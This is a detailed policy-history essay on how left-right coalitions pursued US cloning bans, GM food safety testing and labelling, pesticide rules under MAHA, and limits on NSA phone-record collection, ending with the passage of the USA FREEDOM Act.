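The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001* (2001) defined human cloning as putting nuclear material from a human somatic cell into an egg with no working nucleus, so as to produce an organism, "at any stage of development", that is genetically virtually identical to a person living or dead. Anyone who knowingly did this would have faced up to ten years in prison, and anyone who profited from it would have faced a civil penalty of at least $1 million. The bill still allowed scientists to clone DNA, animals,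 and human cells other than embryos.

Opponents on the House Judiciary Committee thought the definition might also cover a fertility treatment in which doctors add fluid from a healthy donor's egg to another woman's egg. The fluid carries a little of the donor's DNA. Their reading seems strained, because that DNA comes from outside the nucleus and the treated egg keeps its own nucleus. The committee could still have removed any doubt by exempting fertility treatment, but it rejected an amendment to do so by 17 votes to 10.

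In *Legislative Updates*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) counted twelve cloning bills in 2001 and 2002 and found that they defined cloning in similar ways but differed in what they prohibited. More than half would have banned only reproductive cloning.

The Weldon bill also became broader. Weldon's first version, in April 2001, made it a crime to ship or receive a cloned embryo. The July version added "any product derived from such embryo". In the House Judiciary Committee's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001* (2001), the dissenting members pointed out that if British researchers used cloned embryos to develop a cure for cancer, importing it would be a crime. The majority rejected an exemption for medical treatments. According to the dissenters, its only argument was that the exemption might give researchers a financial reason to clone more embryos.

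### Stalemate in the Senate

Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, sponsored the same total ban in the Senate. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the main rival bill in May 2002. It would have banned reproductive cloning but allowed cloning for research under the federal rules that protect human subjects. Its supporters also came from both left and right, including the liberals Edward Kennedy and Dianne Feinstein and the anti-abortion conservatives Orrin Hatch and Strom Thurmond.

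The Senate was about evenly divided on the total ban, and roughly a dozen members were undecided. Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, offered votes on both bills without amendments, with Brownback's first. According to California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans 'Appear Dead' in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*, Brownback refused because he feared that if his bill failed, its supporters would vote for the narrow one to pass some restriction. He asked for the right to amend the rival bill, Daschle declined, and the talks collapsed on 12 June 2002.

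Brownback's fear shows how the demand for a wider ban got in the way of the narrower one that had agreement. Almost every senator was ready to ban reproductive cloning, and he expected many of his own supporters to settle for that if they could get nothing more. The order of the votes in Daschle's plan favoured the bill Daschle preferred, but the plan was probably the best chance of a federal ban on cloning a child. Brownback, the leading opponent of cloning, turned it down.

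The religious groups argued that a law allowing scientists to make cloned embryos while forbidding anyone to implant them would require every such embryo to die. The National Right to Life Committee called such proposals "clone and kill" bills. The Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB) wrote in its *Letter to Senate on the Harkin/Feinstein Cloning Bill (S. 2439)* (2002) that the bill did not ban any human cloning. Anyone who believes that an embryo has a right to life could reasonably prefer no law to this one.

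The progressives did not cause the bill's wide scope, since Weldon's first version came before their statements. But their arguments made it harder to narrow, because a ban on reproductive cloning alone would not stop research from creating a market in eggs. The case fits the definition of bundling, since a broader measure was attached to a demand that nearly everyone accepted, although the broader measure was the religious groups' main goal.

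The moratorium might have been a compromise, but it had no sponsor. *Coalition Urges a Ban on All Human Cloning* (Leonard, 2002) reported that Brownback, Kennedy and Feinstein all rejected it. The biotechnology industry's lobby said a moratorium on research was simply a ban. In July 2002, a month after the talks failed, the President's Council recommended a four-year moratorium by ten votes to seven. Two of the ten had no ethical objection to research cloning and wanted more time for debate.

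### Could a narrow ban have worked?

The coalition's best reply was that a narrow ban would fail at its own purpose. The Judiciary Committee's majority argued that once laboratories could legally make cloned embryos, nobody could control what happened to them, because people might stockpile or sell them and implantation is a fairly easy procedure done in private. Andrew Kimbrell, speaking for progressive environmental, consumer and women's health groups, called enforcement after implantation a "regulatory nightmare" (*Testimony of Mr. Andrew Kimbrell*, 2002). He compared the narrow ban to fighting a drug war while encouraging the mass production of drugs for legal purposes.

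But governments do allow companies to mass-produce morphine, and they license the makers and track the shipments. Kimbrell went on to say that research cloning could be acceptable if a strict procedure tracked the chain of custody of every cloned embryo. Other bills already contained parts of such a system. James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered a substitute for the Weldon bill that would have required anyone performing nuclear transfer to register with the federal health department, but the House voted it down. In 2003 Hatch introduced a narrow ban that also prohibited keeping a cloned embryo for more than 14 days, doing the research in a laboratory that handled eggs for fertility patients, or selling eggs for more than reasonable compensation.

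These rules addressed several of the progressives' objections and some of the worry about enforcement. They could not satisfy the bishops, because the embryos would still die. They also would not have stopped payments to donors, since Hatch's bill let women receive money for their time and inconvenience.

A total ban would also have been hard to enforce. Norsigian told the Senate that any rule would run into the privacy of doctors and patients, the difficulty of telling a cloned embryo from an ordinary one, and the ease of moving the technology beyond the reach of the law. A total ban followed the same reasoning as some proposals to prohibit superintelligence, which is to ban an early step because nobody can police the last one. That works best when the early step is easier to detect, but making an embryo in a dish is about as easy to hide as implanting one. A total ban would have removed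 the legal supply of cloned embryos, so a rogue clinic would have needed its own cloning experts, but the dissenters noted that the clinic could also have gone to Britain.

Britain allowed research cloning under licence and granted scientists in Newcastle a licence in August 2004. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child there or anywhere else. This is weak evidence that a narrow ban works, because cloning turned out to be very difficult in humans. In 2004 and 2005 a South Korean team led by Hwang Woo Suk announced stem cells from cloned human embryos, but Seoul National University found that the team had fabricated both results. Scientists in Oregon first produced such cells in 2013. By then researchers could turn adult cells directly into similar stem cells without using eggs or embryos, which made the dispute much less urgent.

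### The later votes and the United Nations

In December 2002 Clonaid, a company tied to a religious sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned baby but never produced proof. The House passed Weldon's bill again in February 2003, by 241 votes to 155, and it stalled in the Senate. When Brownback reintroduced his bill in 2005, he dropped the ban on importing products derived from cloned embryos but kept the ban on research.

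In June 2007 the House voted on a bill from Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, that banned only implanting a cloned embryo in a uterus. Weldon opposed it. Asked about settling for half a loaf, he said "half a loaf is worse", according to Space Daily's *US House Defeats Cloning Bill*. The administration also strongly opposed any bill that banned reproductive cloning alone, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2007). The bill needed a two-thirds majority under the fast procedure its sponsors had chosen, but it did not get even a simple majority, losing by 204 to 213. The Washington Times (2007) counted 182 Republicans and 31 Democrats against it. Some of the opposition may have been tactical, since a vote on funding for stem cell research was due the next day.

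The same dispute took place at the United Nations. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, a practice almost every government opposed. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to cover research cloning too, and the negotiators gave up on a binding text. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration asked governments to outlaw every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting life (United Nations, 2005).

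A government could read the declaration as saying that all human cloning is incompatible with human dignity, or as banning only the kinds that are. Britain voted against it and continued to license cloning research. The diplomats got the declaration adopted by weakening its text, whereas the sponsors of the total ban in Congress had not narrowed their bill, and it never became law.

| Question | Weldon bill (2001, 2003) | Hatch bill (2003) | UN declaration (2005) |
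|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Nuclear transfer that produces a human embryo, for any purpose | Nuclear transfer to produce a child, with limits on research | "All forms of human cloning", with a qualification |
| What must somebody test or measure? | Whether a cloned embryo exists | Whether anyone tried to start a pregnancy; the embryo's age | Not stated |
| Who does it? | Prosecutors and courts | Prosecutors and courts, with review boards for research | Each member state |
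| What counts as passing? | No cloned embryo at any stage | No attempt at pregnancy, and no embryo older than 14 days | Not stated |
| What happens on failure? | Up to ten years in prison, and at least $1 million if for profit | Criminal and civil penalties | Nothing |

### The law today

No federal statute prohibits cloning a human being. The FDA says that nobody may try it without the agency's permission, because a cloned embryo affects the body by making a woman pregnant and therefore counts as a drug or a biological product. Some legal scholars doubt that the law covers cloning. The Supreme Court had rejected the FDA's similar claim over tobacco a year before the agency wrote to researchers about cloning in March 2001. The biotechnology industry accepted the FDA's authority and preferred it to a new law.

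Federal money is much more firmly restricted. Since 1996 a clause in the annual health spending act, known as the Dickey Amendment, has barred the health department from paying for research that creates or destroys human embryos, expressly including cloned ones. The clause does not apply to private money. It lapses with each spending act, so Congress has to keep renewing it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, a draft stopgap, refers back to the 2026 health spending act for its terms.

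One of the progressives' demands, a patent ban, did become law in the same way. After the talks collapsed in June 2002, Brownback tried to add a ban on patents for cloned embryos to a terrorism insurance bill, but the Senate blocked it by voting 65 to 31 to limit debate. The spending act for 2004 then barred the patent office from issuing patents on human organisms, and Congress made the rule permanent in 2011. Congress passed the ban without settling whether research cloning should be legal.

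States filled part of the gap. In April 2006 the Congressional Research Service counted 15 states with cloning laws, 13 of which banned reproductive cloning. Six of the 13 clearly banned research cloning too, while California and New Jersey expressly allowed it. Virginia's law does not define "human being", so it is unclear whether it covers research cloning. Some states have since changed their rules. Missouri's voters, for example, banned reproductive cloning and protected research cloning in November 2006. In a state with no such law, a privately funded clinic that wanted to clone a child would still face only the FDA's disputed claim of authority over cloning.

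## Genetically modified food: from safety testing to a label

The coalition against human cloning kept its exact wording but never got a law. Campaigners on genetically modified (GM) food got a federal law in 2016, which requires a label. Many critics had started with a different demand in the early 1990s, when they wanted the government to assess the safety of every GM food before it went on sale. That assessment is still voluntary in the United States.

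To make a GM crop, scientists insert DNA, often from a bacterium, into plant cells and grow whole plants from those cells. Most GM crops on American farms make their own insecticide or survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate. By the mid-2010s more than 90% of American maize and soya was GM.

### A consultation that companies could skip

American food law gives the FDA two main ways to deal with a dangerous substance in food. It can seize food already on sale that may injure people. It has more power over additives, because the maker must show with reasonable certainty that an additive is harmless and get the FDA's approval before selling it. But substances that experts generally recognise as safe, such as vinegar, don't count as additives, and a company may decide for itself whether its substance meets that standard.

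The FDA's *Statement of Policy* of May 1992 relied mostly on the agency's power to seize unsafe food. It presumed that inserted DNA was safe, because all plants and animals contain DNA, and that new proteins were safe if they closely resembled those people already eat. A novel protein, such as an unfamiliar sweetener, would probably need approval as an additive. The policy encouraged companies to consult the agency before selling a new food but left them legally responsible for its safety. It did not require labels to disclose the breeding method, because the FDA knew of no evidence that GM foods as a class were riskier than others. Labels might still be needed for specific hazards, such as a warning for people with allergies on a tomato with an added peanut protein.

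Critics wanted the additive rules to apply to all GM foods. They included environmental groups and Jeremy Rifkin, who later organised the progressive statement against cloning. Their demand did well on the five questions, largely because Congress had answered them for additives in 1958. The company would test each inserted substance, the FDA would review the results, the standard would be a reasonable certainty of no harm, and the company could not sell a product that failed. The testing was the weak point, because toxicologists usually feed animals many times the amount of an additive that people eat, and feeding a rat that much tomato would upset its diet in other ways.

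By 2008, the FDA had used the food additive process for a GM crop only once, at the developer's request, according to GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops*. Calgene, the maker of the slow-softening Flavr Savr tomato, asked the agency to review a bacterial protein that protects plant cells from certain antibiotics, and the FDA approved the protein in 1994.

### The rule that stalled

In 1999 the FDA announced three public meetings on GM food, and it later received more than 35,000 written comments. The agency heard no new evidence that the foods on sale were dangerous, but some people doubted that companies would keep consulting it voluntarily. On 18 January 2001, two days before President Bill Clinton left office, the FDA proposed a rule that would require companies to notify it before selling new GM foods.

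The proposal, FDA (2001), would require developers to notify the agency at least 120 days before selling a new GM food. The notice would identify any new substances in the food and how much of them people would eat. It would also cover allergies and antibiotic resistance, and compare the crop's nutrients and natural toxins with those of an ordinary variety. Each insertion of DNA would need its own notice, even if the gene was familiar, because breeders could not control where the DNA landed and it might disrupt a neighbouring gene.

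One example in the proposal was a soya bean with a Brazil nut gene, meant to improve animal feed. The company's own testing found that people allergic to Brazil nuts also reacted to the soya, and the company never sold it. This might suggest that the voluntary system worked. But the FDA also pointed out that its 45 completed consultations covered only nine general kinds of modification, so the good record was a weak guide to the more complicated crops it expected.

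Under the proposed rule, the FDA would have replied to a company's notice without approving the food. It could say that it had no questions, that it needed another 120 days, or that the notice did not support the company's view that the food was lawful and as safe as a comparable one. With either of the last two replies, it would add that it expected the company to keep the food off the market. If the company sold the food anyway, the agency could investigate, and could seize the food if it was unlawful. The proposal specified what a company had to submit much more exactly than the 1992 policy did, but it was less strict about approval than the additive law.

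The Food Marketing Institute (2001), which represents supermarkets, supported the rule, so opposition from the food trade does not fully explain why it stalled. A year after comments closed, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, joined environmental groups in asking the health secretary to finish the rule (CSPI, *Rule on genetically engineered food stalled at FDA*). GAO reported that by July 2008 the FDA still had not done so because it considered voluntary notice sufficient. No later administration finished it either.

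CSPI had meanwhile obtained 14 of the companies' submissions. Its 2003 report, *Plugging the holes in biotech food safety*, found that the GM crops then on sale appeared to be safe, but that Monsanto, Dow AgroSciences and Ciba-Geigy had each declined to give the FDA data it requested on insect-resistant maize. CSPI concluded that even compulsory notice would not be enough, because the FDA summarised each company's analysis instead of making its own, and it wanted approval before sale. CSPI had been one of the most persistent advocates of safety testing, but it did not support compulsory GM labels, so it stayed out of the later labelling campaign.

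The period did produce one precise testing rule. In 2000 campaigners found taco shells containing StarLink, a GM maize that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved only for animal feed. The EPA then stopped granting feed-only approvals to crops that make their own pesticide, and began to require their developers to supply a quick test for the modified gene.

### Why a label was easier to share

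People had asked for labels since the beginning, and a court ruling in 2000 turned that request into a campaign for new laws. The Alliance for Bio-Integrity, whose fellow plaintiffs included scientists and clergy from several religions, had sued the FDA over its 1992 policy. The judge upheld the policy and found that consumers' wish to know about genetic modification did not by itself allow the agency to require a label. Around the same time, Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat, introduced separate bills in Congress for safety testing and for labels, but neither passed.

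The phrase "right to know" appealed to people who would have disagreed about a safety test. Consumer and environmental groups could support it whether they thought GM food was dangerous or merely poorly studied. Organic firms had a commercial interest, since organic rules already forbid GM ingredients and a label on competitors' products would advertise their own. This mix of principled and commercial support is close to Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists. Health-freedom campaigners, who oppose government limits on supplements and alternative medicine, were unlikely to campaign for giving the FDA more power over food, but they could support a label because it required no judgment from the agency.

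Libertarians were divided over compulsory labels. Some distrusted the links between large seed companies and government, and liked letting consumers decide for themselves. Others, including writers at Reason, objected that a compulsory label was still a government order. Many also cared about the powers of the states, which mattered once the industry asked Congress to override state laws.

Campaigners probably had another reason, besides the search for partners, to replace the demand for testing with a demand for labeling. The FDA had shown little interest in compulsory testing, so they turned to the states. A state can order a label fairly cheaply, but it would struggle to run its own safety reviews of crops sold nationwide. Still, labeling was the only one of the two demands that all these partners could support.

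### How left-right was the support?

Public support for labels hardly depended on party. In a New York Times poll in January 2013, 93% of Americans wanted labels on GM food. A 2012 poll for a pro-label campaign found 93% of Democrats and 89% of Republicans in favour. In 2016, the Pew Research Center found that 40% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans thought GM food was worse for health than other food.

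These figures probably exaggerate how much people cared. In a 2013 Rutgers University survey, only 7% of people mentioned genetic modification when asked what else food labels should include, but 73% supported labelling it when asked directly. Economists at Oklahoma State University found in 2015 that 80% of Americans also wanted compulsory labels on food containing DNA, which is in nearly all food.

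Some state politicians also crossed party lines. Lance Harvell, a Republican, sponsored Maine's labelling bill, which passed almost unanimously in 2013, and the state's very conservative governor, Paul LePage, signed it. The law would take effect only if neighbouring states passed similar laws, so legislators risked little by voting for it.

The labeling campaign drew voters and some activists from both left and right, but its allies in Congress came mainly from the left. In 2013 the Senate voted 71 to 27 against an amendment by Bernie Sanders of Vermont to let states require labels, and nearly all its supporters were Democrats or independents who caucused with them. In 2015 the House voted 275 to 150 to block states from requiring labels, with 138 Democrats and 12 Republicans opposed.

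### California and Vermont

In November 2012, Californians voted on Proposition 37, which opened with a complaint that the federal government did not require safety studies of GM food and then proposed mandatory labels. Raw GM produce would have to carry the words "genetically engineered", and processed food would have to state that it was, or might be, partly produced that way. The measure exempted alcohol, restaurant meals, and meat from animals that had eaten GM feed. Until July 2019, it also exempted processed food with no more than ten GM ingredients, each at most 0.5% of the total weight. Consumers could have sued companies without showing any loss.

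A poll in September found 61% of voters in favour and 25% against. Monsanto, DuPont and food manufacturers then helped fund an opposition campaign of about $46 million, five times what supporters spent. It warned of higher grocery bills and frivolous lawsuits, and the measure lost by 51.4% to 48.6%. Joseph Mercola's alternative health products business was one of the largest donors in support. Similar measures narrowly failed in Washington state in 2013 and Oregon in 2014.

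Vermont's legislature passed its own labelling law in 2014, by 28 votes to 2 in the senate and 114 to 30 in the house. It exempted food in which GM material made up no more than 0.9% of the total weight, and let the state fine a company up to $1,000 a day for each unlabelled product. A federal judge refused to block it in 2015. Separate packaging for a state of about 625,000 people was awkward, so companies such as Campbell and General Mills announced labels for the whole country. The industry now had a strong reason to want a federal law.

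### The federal label

Vermont's labeling law took effect on 1 July 2016. Four weeks later President Barack Obama signed a federal law that overrode it, after votes of 63 to 30 in the Senate and 306 to 117 in the House. Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, had negotiated the text. The Organic Trade Association supported the compromise, which let certified organic food carry a "non-GMO" claim without further proof. Other organic firms and most of the labeling campaign opposed it, and the soap maker Dr. Bronner's left the association in protest.

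The law required the Department of Agriculture (USDA) to write a national standard, and let companies choose between words, a symbol and a digital code scannable by phone. It covered food that "contains" genetic material altered in a laboratory, if conventional breeding could not have produced the same change. Before the vote, FDA staff warned that this might leave out oil from GM soya, because refining removes nearly all the DNA. The USDA's lawyer replied that the department would have the power to include such foods. Senators therefore voted for the law knowing that its coverage was in doubt.

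The USDA's 2018 labelling rule did not cover refined ingredients if the modified DNA was undetectable. This excluded many products with sugar from GM beets, soya oil or corn syrup, which are among the main ways Americans eat GM crops. The department also chose the term "bioengineered", although most shoppers knew "GMO". The FDA had set a precedent in 2001, when it found "bioengineered" acceptable for voluntary labels, but not "GMO".

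The 2018 federal rule allowed up to 5% of each ingredient to be GM without disclosure, but only if the presence was accidental or technically unavoidable. Vermont's law set a lower limit of 0.9%, but measured it against the weight of the whole product and exempted amounts below it even if the maker had added them on purpose.

| Question | FDA proposal (2001) | Proposition 37 (2012) | Vermont (2014) | Federal law and rule (2016, 2018) |
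|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | New GM plant foods | Most GM food in shops | Most GM food in shops | Food with detectable modified DNA |
| What must somebody test or measure? | Toxins, nutrients, allergens and new substances | Whether ingredients are GM, and their weight | Total weight of GM material | Whether modified DNA is present |
| Who does it? | The developer, with FDA review | Producers and sellers | Producers and sellers | Manufacturers, with USDA audits |
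| What counts as passing? | As safe as comparable food | A correct label, or an exemption for small amounts until 2019 | A correct label, or no more than 0.9% GM | A correct disclosure, or no more than 5% of an ingredient by accident |
| What happens on failure? | The FDA expects no sale, and may seize unlawful food | Lawsuits by the state or consumers | Fines of up to $1,000 a day | No recall or federal fine; the USDA publishes its audit findings |

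The label rules are exact, in some ways more exact than the FDA's proposal, but they only determine whether a food is GM and would not produce any information about whether it is safe.

### The appeal court's ruling

Retailers and consumer groups sued over the federal rule in 2020. In 2022 a district judge largely upheld it but sent the digital and text-message options back to the USDA. On 31 October 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed much of that decision. The judges wrote that failure to detect modified material "is not legally equivalent" to its absence, as quoted in the University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture's *9th Circuit Court tells USDA’s Agricultural Marketing Service to rework bioengineered food*. They also told the lower court to strike down the digital and text-message options, but they let the word "bioengineered" stand,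 according to FDA Law Blog (2025).

The old rule remained in force while the lower court decided when it should end. Both sides agreed that the exclusion for refined food should end on 1 January 2028, National Law Review reported in July 2026. The plaintiffs wanted the digital and text-message options to end on the same day, but the USDA asked for another year for those. The department planned to propose a revised rule in August 2026. The campaigners may recover in court some of what they lost in Congress and at the USDA, more than a decade after Vermont acted.

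### Is the label about safety?

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. In a 2015 Pew survey, 88% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) considered GM food safe, compared with 37% of the public. Shortly before California's vote, the AAAS board had argued that a mandatory label would mislead and needlessly alarm people.

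Supporters of labels reply that safety is only one reason to care about how food is made. Shoppers may object to the power of seed companies, the use of weedkiller or the movement of genes between species. The National Academies partly agreed. They thought that public health did not justify a compulsory label, but that the question also involved social and economic choices beyond the science. This is a good argument for labels, but a safety campaign that adopts it has given up its original claim. The campaign for Proposition 37 used both arguments, which made it easy for scientists to attack.

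Labels may also frighten shoppers less than feared. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys from Vermont with national ones and found that opposition to GM food fell by about 19% in Vermont after the labels appeared.

In June 2012 the American Medical Association opposed special labels for GM food but supported compulsory safety assessment before sale, almost the reverse of the campaign's position. The original demand for safety testing therefore had a powerful, conservative-minded ally in medicine just as the campaign was asking California for labels instead. It is hard to say whether an alliance with the doctors would have moved the FDA, but CSPI held a similar position, and the two together would have been difficult to dismiss as hostile to science.

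### Europe: testing, labels and national bans

The European Union adopted the demands for both safety testing and labelling. A GM food needs a safety assessment and approval before sale, and since 2004 it has also needed a label, even if it is a refined oil with no detectable DNA. Food is exempt from the label if the GM material is accidental and makes up no more than 0.9% of an ingredient. Greens pushed for strict rules, as did conservative governments that wanted to protect small farms and regional food. Germany's agriculture minister, Ilse Aigner, a conservative from Bavaria, banned the EU's only widely approved GM crop in 2009. Hungary's constitution, which Viktor Orbán's government wrote, commits the country to farming without GM organisms.

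At first, governments that wanted to ban an approved crop had to claim new evidence of danger, and the EU's food safety agency kept rejecting their evidence. A 2015 directive let them cite farm policy, land use or economic effects instead. Seventeen countries, along with regions of two others, soon opted out of growing GM crops. This too replaced an argument about safety with one that governments could agree on more easily, although the EU still assessed the crops' safety.

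Newer techniques such as gene editing can change a plant's own DNA without leaving foreign genes behind. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved looser rules for these plants (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). Plants whose changes could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding will be treated much like ordinary crops, according to *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026), from Lithuania's Ministry of Environment. Other gene-edited plants remain under the GM rules, with some adjustments, and governments can still ban their cultivation. Oils & Fats International reported that a two-year implementation period would follow.

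### Make America Healthy Again and glyphosate

In the United States, many of the same activists later joined the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) movement around Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Kennedy, an environmental lawyer from a famous Democratic family, had helped sue Monsanto over its glyphosate weedkiller, Roundup. He endorsed Donald Trump in 2024 and became health secretary in 2025. Longtime critics of pesticides now had an ally in a Republican cabinet, alongside farm and chemical interests that opposed them.

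The alliance split over glyphosate. The EPA has consistently found that it does not cause cancer, but the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015. In February 2026 Trump told the agriculture secretary to encourage glyphosate production and use, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). In April, protesters gathered outside the Supreme Court as it heard a case on whether people with cancer could sue Monsanto for failing to warn them. Chellie Pingree, a Democrat from Maine, spoke while Thomas Massie, a libertarian-leaning Republican from Kentucky, looked on, as shown in The New York Sun's *MAHA Movement Scores a Concession From EPA Chief* (2026).

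On 25 June the Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. It held that federal pesticide law, under which the EPA approves each label, overrides state claims that the weedkiller's label should have carried a cancer warning. Lieb (2026) reported that the administration had argued for Monsanto. Federal preemption had already defeated a stricter label for the crops that tolerate the weedkiller.

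Nearly seven in ten people shared the protesters' support for greater restrictions on pesticides in an April survey cited by the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026). That general support doesn't settle which chemicals to restrict, how much residue to allow or who should do the testing. Trump's attempt to calm the anger backfired, according to Horn-Muller's *Trump tried to appease MAHA’s fury over Roundup. It backfired* (2026). Scripps News' *Feud between former Trump officials exposes divisions over MAHA movement* (2026) described how a feud between former administration officials exposed the divisions further after Republican losses in the November midterm elections. Pesticides were one of many issues in those elections, so the losses are weak evidence that the split lost Republicans votes.

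MAHA has had more effect on food additives. In August 2026 the FDA proposed requiring companies to notify it when they decide for themselves that a substance is generally recognised as safe. According to Covington (2026), the proposal exempts foods that have completed the voluntary GM consultation, unless the FDA asked for such a notice. A developer that skipped the consultation might therefore have to notify the agency, which was the main purpose of the 2001 proposal. But the new proposal has no 120-day wait, and companies could start selling before they sent the notice, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) explains.

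## Surveillance: an exact legal demand through a decade of votes

The left-right coalition against government surveillance has hardly changed the wording of its demands since 2013, whereas campaigners on GM food ended up with a label instead of the safety test that many of them had first wanted. The coalition wants the government to collect phone records only when they relate to a particular person under investigation, and to get a warrant before searching for an American's messages. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, after a long argument over one definition. It has never passed the warrant rule, which failed in the House on a tied vote in 2024.

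### Phone records and foreign messages

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the government ask a court for records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such requests in secret, accepted from 2006 that the law covered the records of almost every phone call in the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA) obtained the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because analysts could not know in advance which calls would lead them to a terrorist. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders in June 2013.

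Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the contents of calls and emails of foreigners abroad. The FISA court approves the general procedures once a year, not each target, and there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too. If a student in Chicago emails a professor in Beirut whom the NSA has targeted, an FBI agent can later search the database for the student's address without asking a judge, although the agent would need a warrant to get the same emails from the student's email provider.

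The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, lobbied for limits on this surveillance. So did FreedomWorks, a conservative group that had roots in the Tea Party movement and closed in 2024, and Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group backed by the industrialist Charles Koch. Two Michigan members first led the effort in the House, Justin Amash, a libertarian Republican, and John Conyers, one of the most liberal Democrats. Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican who had chaired the hard-right Freedom Caucus, and Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat who chaired the Progressive Caucus, later worked together on the warrant rule.

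Both left and right could see people like their own supporters among those the FBI had searched for or wiretapped. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that agents had improperly searched section 702 data for information on people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020, suspects in the Capitol riot of January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Many conservatives were also angry that the FBI had wiretapped Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, after making serious errors in its applications. But that wiretap came under a different part of FISA, which already required a judge's approval, so a warrant rule for section 702 would not have prevented it.

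### Seven votes short in 2013

In July 2013 Amash and Conyers proposed an amendment to the annual defence spending bill. It would have barred spending on any section 215 order that did not include a sentence, written out in full in the amendment, limiting collection to records that "pertain to a person who is the subject of an investigation". An order for the records of every Verizon customer clearly would not have met that limit.

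The leaders of the House Intelligence Committee opposed the amendment, as the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2014* (2013) shows. Dutch Ruppersberger, its senior Democrat, called it an "on/off switch" for section 215 and said the authority had stopped a planned attack on the New York subway. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman, said the phone records and another programme had together stopped 54 attacks. Conyers replied that under the amendment the agencies could still conduct any surveillance connected with an actual investigation. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

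Just before the Amash-Conyers vote, the House considered an alternative from Mike Pompeo, a Kansas Republican. It barred the NSA from targeting Americans under section 702 and from collecting the content of their communications under section 215. The law or the administration's policy already prohibited both, and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, called the amendment a "fig leaf". It passed 409 to 12. Stanford CIS (2013) argued that it let members claim they had responded to public concern without affecting the collection of phone records. Opponents of the coalition's demand had offered this substitute, and no coalition partner had asked for it.

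The Amash-Conyers amendment then failed, 205 to 217. According to TheBlaze (2013), 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats voted for it, against the wishes of the Obama administration and the Republican leadership. It would have passed if seven of its opponents had voted for it instead.

### One definition, three versions

In October 2013 James Sensenbrenner, a Wisconsin Republican who had helped write the Patriot Act, and Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, introduced the USA FREEDOM bill. By May 2014 the House sponsors had reached a compromise with committee leaders. Each section 215 order would have to use a "specific selection term", and the government could collect only the records that matched it.

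How much the government could collect then depended on what could count as a term. If the term is a suspect's phone number, the company hands over the records of that number's calls, but if it can be "Verizon", the company hands over the records of all its customers' calls.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 3361* (2014) defined a "specific selection term" as "a term used to uniquely describe a person, entity, or account". The Judiciary and Intelligence committees both approved this version unanimously. The White House then asked for changes in closed talks with House leaders, many of them held in Republican Majority Leader Eric Cantor's Capitol suite. Two weeks later the definition read "a discrete term, such as" one identifying a person, entity, account, address or device.

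The words "such as" turned a closed list into a set of examples. New America's *The Weakened USA FREEDOM Act* (2014), published the day before the House vote, warned that the government might now use a zip code, an area code or the address of an email provider. It also reported that New America's Open Technology Institute, the ACLU, Demand Progress, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology had refused to support the bill. A coalition of technology companies including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple withdrew its support the same day, according to *Oppose USA Freedom Act News Clips House Floor Handout* (2014), a sheet Lofgren's office prepared for members.

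The administration said that the committees' wording could have impeded routine investigations. "There was no effort to soften the ban on bulk collection," a spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times (*White House’s late changes to NSA spying bill shake support*, 2014). The complaint had some merit, since the committees' list left out addresses and devices, which an investigator might well need. But the administration could have asked for those two additions without opening up the list. The newspaper reported that lawmakers had won concessions in return, including advocates who could review the secret court's decisions, but the committees' text had already contained a section on appointing such advocates.

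House leaders allowed no amendments to repair the definition, and the bill passed 303 to 121 on 22 May (Peterson, 2014, *NSA reform bill passes House, despite loss of support from privacy advocates*). Conyers voted for it and Amash against. Reason (2014) saw a small consolation in the requirement that the secret court publish at least a summary of any decision interpreting the crucial phrase.

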